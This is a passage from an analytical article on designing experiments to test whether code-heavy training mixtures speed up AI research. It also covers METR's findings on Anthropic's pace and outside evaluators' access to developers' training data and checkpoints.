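Scores from different companies are even harder to compare, a limitation that Microsoft's AI chief raised, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. But Microsoft also reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set, according to HeadTopics, so developers can apparently use a common test set, even if differences in training text complicate the comparison.

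A better natural experiment would measure how well models predict both code and other text before and after a change in the training mixture. Suppose a developer doubles the share of code, and the new model predicts code as well as the old recipe would with six times the compute, but predicts prose only as well as the old recipe would with four times. General improvements might explain a factor of four in both, leaving a factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) for the effect of the mixture on code. This estimate assumes that the general improvements help code and prose equally. It also overstates the benefit to code if the new mixture made the model worse at prose.

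### A test of pace

None of these designs tests whether better coding speeds up AI research. To test that, a company could give the concentrated model and the usual one the same later training, then randomly assign each research team one of the two without revealing which. It would measure how long teams take to finish whole projects, since faster coding may just leave people waiting for something else. It could also measure the compute-equivalent gain each team discovers with a fixed budget for experiments.

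Every team would have an AI model, so people would have less reason to refuse to take part than in METR's study, where some developers didn't want to work without one. But teams share code and ideas, so those with the weaker model would also benefit from the better one, making the difference look smaller. Assigning whole groups of teams to the same model would reduce this problem but leave fewer independent comparisons.

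A single company could detect a very large speed-up fairly easily, but might never run enough projects to detect a modest one. Suppose project durations typically fall within a factor of 1.6 of the median, which is a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural logarithmic scale. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% speed-up at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 120 projects with each model. To detect a doubling of speed, it would need about nine with each.

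Surveying staff is much cheaper but much less reliable. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey was weak evidence because of its sample size and framing, and because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. METR's later work inside Anthropic showed that self-reports can differ greatly from the company's overall pace. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that staff using the best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

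METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the speed-up. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also cautioned that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. This is evidence that AI can speed up AI development, but a comparison over time can't separate the effect of better coding from that of better general performance. Randomly assigning differently trained models could separate the two effects.

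### Who could run the tests, and who could check them

Open projects could carry out the smallest runs. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model whose performance Bhagia and colleagues predicted used 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so three arms at 5 × 10^23 FLOP each would use about four times as much compute. An open project could also publish its mixtures. The two larger budgets probably require a major developer or a generous donor of compute.

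Outsiders can't get the missing evidence from what the major developers disclose. OpenAI didn't disclose its five largest public data sources, so Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives it no credit for that item. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic describes information about compute and training as commercially sensitive.

The independent evaluators that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 could help test the claim. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic said evaluators would be able to observe training and speak with staff. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and practices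 but can require narrow redactions, and that model architecture remains off limits. METR might therefore be able to check the mixtures and losses in a three-arm test, but not whether the developer chose a suitable model for each arm.

In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In a statement quoted by ITPro, it said assessors could receive model checkpoints, source code, and training and evaluation data when needed for an evaluation. But the first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so none would test whether a mixture speeds up progress. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz argues that brief pilots with limited access to staff fall well short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

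Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that, for independent experiments, METR had asked for access closer to what an employee studying the same questions would have, including training code. With that access and enough compute, evaluators could repeat the smaller experimental arms themselves instead of relying on the developer's results.

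Outside evaluators could still run some checks with less access. Apollo Research divides outside assessments of a training run into checkpoint evaluations, data inspections and process reviews. Evaluators with only the checkpoints could measure each arm's losses on private test sets. Those with the data could confirm the shares of text and the lottery. A process review could cover the tuning effort and any runs the developer left out.

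Publishing the evidence may be the hardest part of such a test. Infobae reports that, according to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from a report on the company's pace of AI development. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

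A successful method of concentrating training would raise that concern. The developer could give its predictions to an evaluator before the largest run and later publish only the gains and losses relative to the usual arm. These ratios would not have to reveal the mixture, the model size or the absolute loss. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator about the undisclosed details, and competitors would learn that concentration had worked.
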